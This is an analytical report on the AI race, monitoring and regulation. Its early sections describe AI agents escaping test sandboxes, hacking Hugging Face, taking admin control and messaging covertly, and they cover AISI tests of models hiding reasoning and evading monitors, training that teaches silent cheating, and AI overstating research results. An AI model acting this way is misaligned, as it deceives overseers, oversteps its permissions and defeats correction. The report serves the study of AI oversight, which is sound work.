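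OpenAI also had warnings that did not depend on these monitors. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an internal software service as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Investigators traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents crashed the service, responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw the agents had used and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet by another route.

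The quick restart is the closest thing to haste in this record, though OpenAI may only have thought it had dealt with an ordinary security flaw. The leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the message board. OpenAI now accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

Its claim about the lost day therefore depends partly on how staff respond to alarms. Staff must now pause the work unless they can dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes, so a day gives them ample time. That rule did not exist in June, when staff saw an alarm and let the test continue. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alarm.

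The claim depends on the monitors too. OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour while reviewing the incident, so it had the benefit of hindsight. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects that detecting misconduct in one record is different from raising useful alarms across millions. Fortune (2026) doubts that monitoring written reasoning is an effective defence, because the AI analysts that helped investigate the break-in made so many mistakes. But those analysts had to reconstruct what a large group of agents had done and why, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong, as a monitor must. OpenAI also found that the models were "highly explicit" in their written reasoning when they tried to deceive the programs grading them, so a monitor would have had plenty to notice.

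OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For models of Astra's class, the rule covers all work with tools. This formally closes the gap, but it also greatly increases how much work OpenAI has to pay to monitor.

### What it costs to keep watching

An AI overseer that runs alongside working agents "creates another inference workload that did not previously exist", the market analyst Brad Gastwirth said in Bomey and Sabin's article. (Inference is the computing a model does when it is used rather than trained.) OpenAI's figure of roughly 20% extra computing power covers this inference for the work it monitors, but not the time people spend checking alarms and reading samples.

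Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, each using $2 of computing power. A cheaper model reads every run for 10 cents. People read one run in 1,000, chosen at random or because the cheaper model flagged it. Each run takes them half an hour to read, at $100 an hour, so six or seven people can read all 100 runs in a day. The agents cost $200,000 a day, the cheaper model $10,000 and the people $5,000, so oversight adds 7.5% to the cost of running the agents.

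Now suppose the price of AI falls to a tenth of what it was, for the agents and the reader alike.

| | Agents | AI reader | People | Added cost of oversight | Share of runs people read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | $200,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | 7.5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| **AI costs a tenth as much** | $20,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 30% | 1 in 1,000 |
| **The company then runs ten times as many agents** | $200,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | 30% | 1 in 1,000 |
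| **The same, without hiring more people** | $200,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | 7.5% | 1 in 10,000 |

Falling prices help a company that keeps the amount of work the same. Its daily bill for oversight drops from $15,000 to $6,000, and it could spend the savings on a stronger AI reader. But lower prices don't make people read faster. A company in a race is also likely to spend the savings on more agents, and then it needs more than 60 people to read the same share of runs. If it keeps its original staff, its total spending is the same as at the start, but the share of runs that people read falls to a tenth of what it was.

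A company can also save money by reading selectively. OpenAI's *Research and Releases* describes a method called LASER, in which simple, cheap classifiers pick out the data most worth examining and a reasoning model examines only that data. If a classifier in the example sent one run in ten to the AI reader, the cost of reading would fall from $10,000 to about $1,000. But nobody would read any misconduct the classifier missed.

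Oversight can also slow an agent down. A monitor that reads a record afterwards causes no delay unless it raises an alarm, but a check before each action makes the agent wait. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks only the actions that need special permissions. If an agent acts every ten seconds and a check takes two seconds, checking every action slows the work by 20%, while checking one action in twenty slows it by 1%. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs it tested. OpenAI had this safeguard in its products but did not use it in the tests, so expense and delay alone are a poor explanation for its absence.

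Building the overseer also takes work. When AISI made a monitor to detect cheating in its own tests, staff revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then tried it on cases that people had found by hand. AISI still treats the amount of cheating the monitor finds as a minimum, because it may miss some cases. Much of this work must be repeated when the models change.

### Why overseers go out of date

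A monitor's catch rate and false-alarm rate measure its performance on particular models. The next model may cheat in ways that nobody has labelled, or have harmless habits that look suspicious. It may also be too capable for the old monitor to check. Suppose a company releases a new model every eight weeks and needs six weeks after each release to test and adjust its monitor. The company would then have a properly tested monitor only a quarter of the time. It could avoid this by doing the work before each release, but that would delay the release by six weeks.

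Better containment goes out of date in the same way. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra warned that agents will be far more capable within six months, so even a well-secured sandbox may not hold them for long. She called focusing only on securing companies' test environments a "losing battle", and wanted enforced rules and new methods for training models that are not motivated to cheat.

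A company can replace a weak monitor with a stronger one, but evidence the model no longer produces is harder to replace. AISI calls a system monitorable to the extent that people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to map how this evidence might disappear. By December, AISI had tested the prediction on new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

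One of these properties is a model's need to write things down. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings. The best of the earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to planning a theft. But the less a model needs to write, the more it could plan without leaving anything for a monitor to read.

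AISI also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones, though they still had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had found little of this ability in the leading models and called the limitation reassuring. AISI's results don't show how often models hide their reasoning without being told to.

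In a third test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This pre-release version, tested with its safeguards switched off, still refused to try 64% of the time, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A newer model, whose maker AISI did not name, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Stronger sandboxes therefore seem to help monitors as well as contain agents, because an escaping agent has to take more actions that a monitor can see.

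### Better models that write less

A developer's models can become harder to monitor even if it cuts no corners. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, traces part of the change to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

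Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining could solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Some changes to a model's design had the same effect. Later training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, could make a model better at controlling what it writes. They call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that can hide its reasoning may not do so. They still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

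One plausible reason is that people often write down an answer without the working. A model that predicts such text well has probably learned to do some of the working internally.

Developers compete hard to improve pretraining, and as they improve it they lose visibility into their models' reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence of this link and asks every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the difficulty of the problems they can solve without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI has done so. The essay also points to reports that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped transformer", a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. This design lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down.

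Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, soon after Astra appeared, safety researchers thought it reasoned less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had helped write a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes, and he also co-wrote the November study. The loss of visible reasoning matters a good deal to OpenAI because the company made monitoring written reasoning a main part of its response to the Hugging Face break-in. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that OpenAI also used such monitoring for key evidence that Astra was well behaved. If a model writes down less of its reasoning, a clean result from such monitoring is weaker evidence.

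Developers can recover some of the lost visibility by paying for more computing power. An earlier study, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, found that in almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read a model's written reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. But the smaller model uses more computing power for the same result, so a company that chose it for easier monitoring would have higher costs than a rival that did not, and customers would see no difference in the answers.

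### When training rewards a clean record

Companies can also damage a monitor by using it to train the model it watches. Suppose a model gets 1 point when its program passes a set of tests, even by cheating, and loses 1 point when the monitor finds a plan to cheat in the model's written reasoning. On a task it cannot solve honestly, the model gets 0 if it fails, 0 if it writes down a plan to cheat and carries it out, and 1 if it cheats without writing down the plan. Training strengthens whatever behavior gets the most reward, so here it would teach the model to cheat silently.

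*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites earlier experiments by Baker and colleagues, which found that training against a monitor can encourage models to conceal their cheating. The same training may stop some models from cheating. Alarms fall in either case, so the company can no longer use the monitor to distinguish the two, and a company in a hurry could easily take the fall as proof that the model has improved.

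OpenAI accidentally let the rewards in some models' training depend on their written reasoning. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have made the models much harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the evidence fairly reassuring, and its reviewer said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the monitor's findings out of the rewards, but it then gives up an easy way to make its models look safer.

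The damage may also be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that encourages a model to keep as much information as possible in its written reasoning about what it goes on to do. This restored much of the lost monitorability in test models, including some that researchers had trained directly against a monitor. It also made undamaged models easier to monitor on three sets of tests. The result is good evidence that developers can do something about lost monitorability. It does not establish that the method would work on a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of reasoning without writing it down, and a company would have to repeat the training, and check that it had worked, for every new model.

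### Having AI do the safety research

If AI speeds up the development of new models, people may be unable to produce new overseers and safety methods fast enough. One response is to have AI do the safety research as well, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for in *AI for AI safety* (2025).

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same faster. In the other, people use AI systems they can safely control to improve safety methods, measure risks and make it easier to limit dangerous development. This work makes it safe to use somewhat stronger systems, which can do still more of it. The second loop needs to keep up with the first or slow it down.

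The plan relies on what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", a period when AI systems are capable enough to contribute a lot to safety but not yet capable enough to overpower the people using them. If this period lasts long enough, developers could get far more safety research than human experts could produce. Thousands of copies of a model could test overseers, look for weaknesses in sandboxes and label misconduct in records. This is the strongest argument for the plan, because otherwise a fixed number of human researchers would have to keep pace with AI systems that keep growing in number and speed.

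But AI may speed up safety research less than research on capabilities. Suppose a project takes people ten weeks, and AI can do everything except the final checking ten times faster. If people must spend two of those weeks checking a safety result, the project takes 2.8 weeks, about 3.6 times faster than before. A project to make a model more capable may need only a day of human checking, because a higher test score shows that it worked. That project would take about 1.2 weeks, more than eight times faster than before. The companies would be doing more safety research than ever, but it would still fall behind their capabilities research.

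Carlsmith recognises that people may be unable to judge the research well enough, and that AI systems with goals of their own could deliberately do it badly. In either case, an AI system could write a clear paper with working code and still draw the wrong conclusion, for instance by testing a monitor only on misconduct that is easy to notice. Nobody can yet test whether a safety method will work on a model that does not exist, whereas people can check a bridge design against well-understood physics before it is built.

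Small error rates matter because safety arguments combine many results. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 findings, of which 100 are wrong, and human reviewers catch 60 of those without rejecting any correct ones. About 4% of the remaining findings are wrong. If a company's case for continuing to train a model depends on 20 of them, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 58%, assuming the errors are independent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that they may be correlated, so several findings that seem to confirm one another could share the same mistake.

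An AI system's report may also overstate its results, and people can catch this more easily in some kinds of research than in others. Suppose a company asks an AI system to invent a training method as good as one its own researchers have devised but not published. The system's method brings only a tenth of the improvement, but its report calls the project a success.

The company can detect the exaggeration because it knows how much its researchers' method improved a model and can measure whether the new method does as well. A safety researcher reading an AI system's report on a new kind of monitor often has no such figure for comparison, and a company eager to resume training has a reason to accept a favorable report.

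For now, AI seems most useful in safety research where people can easily check its work, such as finding flaws in a sandbox that a person can then reproduce. A racing company must also be willing to use its AI systems for this work when they could be building its next model. Even if it is willing, it may respond to more productive safety research by going faster, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain in Gan's calculations.

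## Whether companies can be held to common rules

OpenAI estimates that monitoring everything a company's models do would take 20% more computing power. If progress depended only on computing power, a company that did this would do ten months' work in a year and finish two months behind a rival that monitored nothing. A rule requiring both companies to monitor their models would slow them equally. It could also set how sensitive the monitors must be, so that no company could save time by making its monitors less sensitive.

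Some people think neither goodwill nor AI overseers can keep the race safe without rules that bind every competitor, because a careful company can change its mind and an overseer works only as well as its owner lets it. In June 2026, Donald Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for AI developers. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, responded that voluntary frameworks "are not enough" and that the government needs the power to block dangerous releases, according to China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026).

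### What the employees asked for

The employees' statement of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior safety staff at Google. They wrote that the world may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

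Such tools would have to include a way to check that a rival has slowed down. Building them early makes sense even to people who doubt a slowdown will be necessary, because a government that discovered the need during an emergency would have no time to invent them.

The statement may also have given companies a little more reason to expect cooperation from one another, because senior people at several rivals signed the same text. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In a stag hunt, all the companies may privately want to slow down, but each will keep racing if it doesn't know that the others want to as well.

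But most of the signatories cannot commit their employers to anything, and common knowledge of a wish to slow down does not help if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented on the same page that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

### What Amodei asks for and what Anthropic does

In June 2026, Amodei was asking for mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). By September, he also wanted limits on speed. His essay that month set out three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order.

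1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading company would admit them to check that it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, which depends on how China responds.

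Embedded evaluators come first because a promise to slow down means little if nobody can check it. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison makes his proposal look somewhat stronger than it is, because bank supervisors have legal authority and the bank cannot remove them, while an evaluator invited by a company needs the company's continued permission to stay.

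In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a US law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. He also described what Anthropic was already doing. The commentator Michael Parekh summarises both in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

| Principle | What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes regular risk reports under its own policy |
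| **Testing and auditing** | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block both releases and internal training | Has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Evaluators at every frontier company | Has begun working with them |
| **Speed limit** | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one | Waits 14 days |
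| **Pacing the frontier** | Capability thresholds that block models without matching gains in safety and security | Has delayed training its next model from November to January at least |

None of Anthropic's own steps gives an outsider the power to stop the company, and Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. But they have taken staff away from building capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from that work to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Undoing a reorganisation of that size takes longer than dropping a promise.

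The two lists differ most in the wait after each new model. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes this difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. If Anthropic alone waited 90 days after each new model, a rival that did not wait could use the time to overtake it.

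### How a waiting period slows the race

Suppose a new model doubles the speed of a company's research, and with its help the company could build the next model in 120 days. If the company waits before using the new model, it works at half that speed with the older one, so each day of waiting delays the next model by half a day. A 14-day wait delays it by 7 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by 30 to 45.

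If the new model made research ten times as fast, each day of waiting would delay the company's research by nine-tenths of a day. The rule therefore slows a company most when AI is accelerating its research most, which is when Amodei thinks people are most likely to lose control. It also lets the company use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. This gives safety research a head start, though 14 days is short if people have to check the results.

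The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's version is nearly worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that AI, once it can improve itself, needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Six of Anthropic's 14-day waits would delay that moment by at most 84 days, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei says researchers could put to good use. The waits of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law would roughly meet that standard, adding at most 12 to 18 months.

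Häggström would prefer to stop altogether. He compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour would not be enough. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He defends the 14-day delay as a first step that Anthropic may lengthen, and says that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

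The wait needs a clear trigger, whatever its length. If a law applied it only to models at least 20% more capable than the last, a company could release five improvements of 4% each and end up nearly 22% ahead without waiting. Lawmakers could prevent this by measuring from the last model that triggered a wait, but they would still need a measure of capability that companies cannot easily manipulate. Amodei credits OpenAI with proposing perplexity as such a measure.

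### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Their companies agreed to set up four layers of control.

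1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

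The design has an advantage over a published safety framework because bad news can reach people who do not run the company day to day. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that received the same warnings directly might also have ignored them, but the executives could not have made that decision for it.

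The accord creates no legal requirements or penalties and sets no limit on the speed of AI development. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Only the six companies signed it, so it does not cover Chinese developers or smaller American ones such as Thinking Machines, Schulman's employer. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

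The commitments had no dates for two months, until the White House published some on 3 December after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of its board committee.

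Dates make it easier to notice a broken promise. But the auditors will arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to use to judge the controls. Those standards are internal, so each company may be judged by rules it wrote itself. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so one could spend a year on its first report while the company released several new models.

### What an audit can change in a race

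In a stag hunt with the payoffs used earlier, a company keeps its safety practices if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If a credible audit of the rival raises that estimate from 50% to 90%, the company will keep practices it would otherwise have cut. Audits can therefore prevent a race to the bottom without punishing anyone, provided rivals learn the results. Under the accord, however, the auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's board. Unless the companies publish the findings or share them in their regular meetings on standards, the audits give rivals no assurance.

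In a prisoner's dilemma, assurance that a rival will be careful is not enough, because a company with a careful rival gets 4 for cutting safety and only 3 for keeping it. Suppose an auditor has a probability *d* of catching a company that cuts safety, and imposes a penalty *F* when it does. Cutting safety while the rival is careful is then worth 4 − *dF* on average, so a company will keep its practices if *dF* is greater than 1. If the rival is careless, cutting is worth 2 − *dF* and keeping is worth 0, so *dF* must be greater than 2. If the auditor catches half of all violations, the penalty must be above 2 to keep a company careful when its rival is careful, and above 4 to keep it careful whatever its rival does.

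In this game, the deterrent is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so if the penalty is zero, even a perfect auditor changes nothing. A published finding could act as a penalty if it drove away customers or staff. That is more likely when the finding concerns a fault customers care about, such as an agent that leaks their data, than when it concerns the use of a new model to speed up research.

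Audits also check whether a company follows its safety procedures, and a company can follow them all while developing new models as fast as it can. Gan therefore expects that audits alone won't slow the race. They would be more useful alongside a limit on the speed of development, which would give auditors something definite to check. For example, an evaluator inside a company could use its computer records to determine whether a new model had worked on its successor during the waiting period.

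An auditor with a small staff would need AI overseers to search those records, as METR did at OpenAI, and would miss whatever the overseers missed. A rule could require companies to give auditors enough computing power and access to unrestricted models, both of which OpenAI gave METR voluntarily.

A company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that evaluators have no financial ties to the companies they examine, and that a system of ratings and assignments be used to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder. The companies have made no such arrangement public under the accord.

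### Binding law in Europe and America

The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Act also covers American and Chinese companies that sell their models in Europe, so it comes closer to a common rule than the accord does.

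The power over market access probably matters more than the fines. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could pay at most €1.2 billion. If a month's lead raised a €1 trillion company's value by 1%, the company would gain €10 billion, more than eight times that fine. Losing European customers for several months could cost much more than the fine, and competitors would gain those customers.

The Act does not limit how fast companies develop AI, and it may not cover the most dangerous stage of development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of unreleased models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month over agents that escaped from tests. However, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates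 OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, a company could use a powerful model internally for months before the Act applied to it. Amodei's principles would avoid this problem by covering training and internal use from the start.

In the United States, Senate negotiators were working on a law with some of the same powers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September that their draft would let the government block unsafe models, override state AI laws, and give AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, known as a duty of care. By the morning of the accord, the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, wrote that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election. The accord gave opponents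 of a law an alternative to point to, though it cannot have caused the stall because nobody had signed it yet.

Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They blocked one of them, which would have made safety reviews mandatory, on the same day that Trump and the executives signed the accord. A bill can skip the usual Senate debate only if no senator objects, so the defeat is weak evidence of how many senators would vote for such a law. Senator Mark Warner promised to keep pushing for his own AI safety bill after a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

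Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which improves the chances of a bill. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome opponents' delaying tactics. Trump, who dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September, can also veto whatever passes, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

Meanwhile, states are acting on their own, and one of the main disputes is whether a federal law should override them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, accepted that a federal law could replace state rules on the specific safety functions it covered. By November, Amodei wanted the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they comply with the law. Mowshowitz (2026),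 in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, though he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

States can act where other rules are lacking, but their action may bind only one competitor. Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If it succeeded against OpenAI alone, OpenAI would slow down while its rivals remained free to continue. A state law that applied to every developer would avoid this.

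### Whose interests the rules would serve

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's established companies shape its rules to suit themselves. The danger is real, because large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily. If testing costs $100 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that brings in $50 billion, but 10% for one that brings in $1 billion.

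Amodei's plan limits this problem by exempting companies that are well behind the frontier, though a small company would face the full cost just as it caught up. The speed limit would hurt the leader most if it applied only to models that advance the frontier. A follower whose new model matched the leader's could use it immediately and narrow the gap while the leader waited. A leader trying to keep competitors out would have little reason to want such a rule. The charge of capture is stronger against rules on testing and licensing, where lawmakers could address it by paying for some of the tests or scaling the duties to a company's size.

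Sacks also objects that outside evaluators would be unaccountable. METR is a private nonprofit that no voter can remove, and employee-like access would show its staff some of the industry's most valuable secrets. If such an organisation could veto a model, it would have a great deal of power and little obligation to explain itself. But the evaluators Anthropic has admitted can only check and report. Under Amodei's proposal, the power to block a model would depend on tests by the government or by evaluators it licenses, and the government could withdraw a licence. A law could also give companies a right of appeal and require evaluators to publish their reasons. Without evaluators, companies would make the same decisions alone, and the public would have even less say over them.

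Karpf objects, on grounds of self-interest, to letting the leading company set everyone's pace. Anthropic has a lot to gain from a reputation for caution. It went public in November, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei published his second essay. Investors may have thought that the proposed rules would protect Anthropic's position, or that a six-week delay would cost less than its critics and admirers supposed. Either way, the rise makes it harder to see the announcement as a sacrifice.

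A proposal can serve the company that makes it and still be good for everyone else. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a selfish company and a public-spirited one might ask for the same law. Karpf's objection applies to who sets the rules, not to whether there should be any. The details deserve the most suspicion, because if Anthropic chose the length of the wait and the capability that triggers it, it could choose them to suit its release schedule. That is a good reason for a public agency to choose them instead.

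### The antitrust problem

If the leading companies all want to slow down, they might agree to do it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that, on the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But an agreement between rivals to sell less capable products or release them later looks much like the cartels that antitrust law exists to prevent. Customers would lose the benefits of competition, and the companies would save money on chips and research.

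A good motive may not protect companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Court held that the argument that competition is dangerous in a particular field should be made to Congress. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support.

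The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree on. They can usually share security warnings or methods for testing models, since neither stops anyone from competing. Plans for training runs and release dates are much more sensitive. An embedded evaluator could help by telling each company whether its rivals had kept to a limit, without revealing their plans. Each company can also choose its own waiting period, as Anthropic has done. But if Anthropic publicly offered to wait 60 days on condition that OpenAI did the same, an antitrust enforcer might see the offer as an invitation to collude. The law therefore obstructs the conditional promises that would be most useful in a stag hunt. It also makes it harder for companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved, as Schulman wants them to.

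The accord does not clearly solve the antitrust problem. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the administration is unlikely to prosecute them for meetings it encouraged. But a president's approval does not change the antitrust laws, and state governments and private parties can also sue under them.

Congress could pass a narrow antitrust exemption for agreements on AI safety, perhaps requiring a public agency to approve each one. This would be easier than designing a complete system of regulation, and it would help companies that are willing to slow down if the others do. But it would not bind a company that preferred to keep racing. To bind that company, Congress would have to set the limit itself, with a penalty that outweighs the value of getting ahead.

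## Rivalry between states and the military use of AI

No authority can bind both the United States and China the way Congress can bind every AI company in the United States. If either country broke a promise to slow down, the other could only retaliate or start racing again. States may also fear losing the race more than companies do, because a company that comes second can still make money, while a government may believe that coming second to a hostile power would end its country's independence.

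This fear changes how much danger a government will accept. In the calculation used earlier, a side that builds superintelligence gains *W* if it keeps control and loses *D* if it does not, so with *D* at nine times *W*, a mutual pause is better unless the chance of losing control is below 10%. Now suppose a government expects its rival to build superintelligence if it holds back, at a cost to itself of *L*. Holding back is then worth −*L*, and the government will build if the chance of losing control is below

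(*W* + *L*)/(*W* + *D*).

If *L* is five times *W*, a government will accept a risk of up to 60%. If losing is as bad as a catastrophe, it will accept any risk short of certainty. The formula assumes that a government will win if it races. If it has an even chance of winning, the 60% limit falls to 43%, still more than four times the risk it would accept if it knew its rival had stopped.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes three strategists who compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that it could lead officials to tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control".

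### The case for keeping ahead of China

The best argument for racing starts from a concern for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead over China so that it could use part of it for safety work when AI began to improve itself rapidly. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He argued that if it slowed down without a lead, a less careful government might reach superintelligence first.

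Aschenbrenner also feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Rendall and his co-authors, who oppose racing, call this fear reasonable because the technology would give a government enormous power to coerce and manipulate people.

Some advocates of a slowdown also want a lead over rival states. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (Collins, 2026). *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He considers these positions compatible because a country that is well ahead has room to slow down.

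### How the race could defeat its own purpose

Rendall and his co-authors, two of whom wrote *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if the United States races, it risks losing, provoking a war, and losing control of AI altogether.

The United States could lose because at most one side can win, and spies could quickly erase whatever lead it had.

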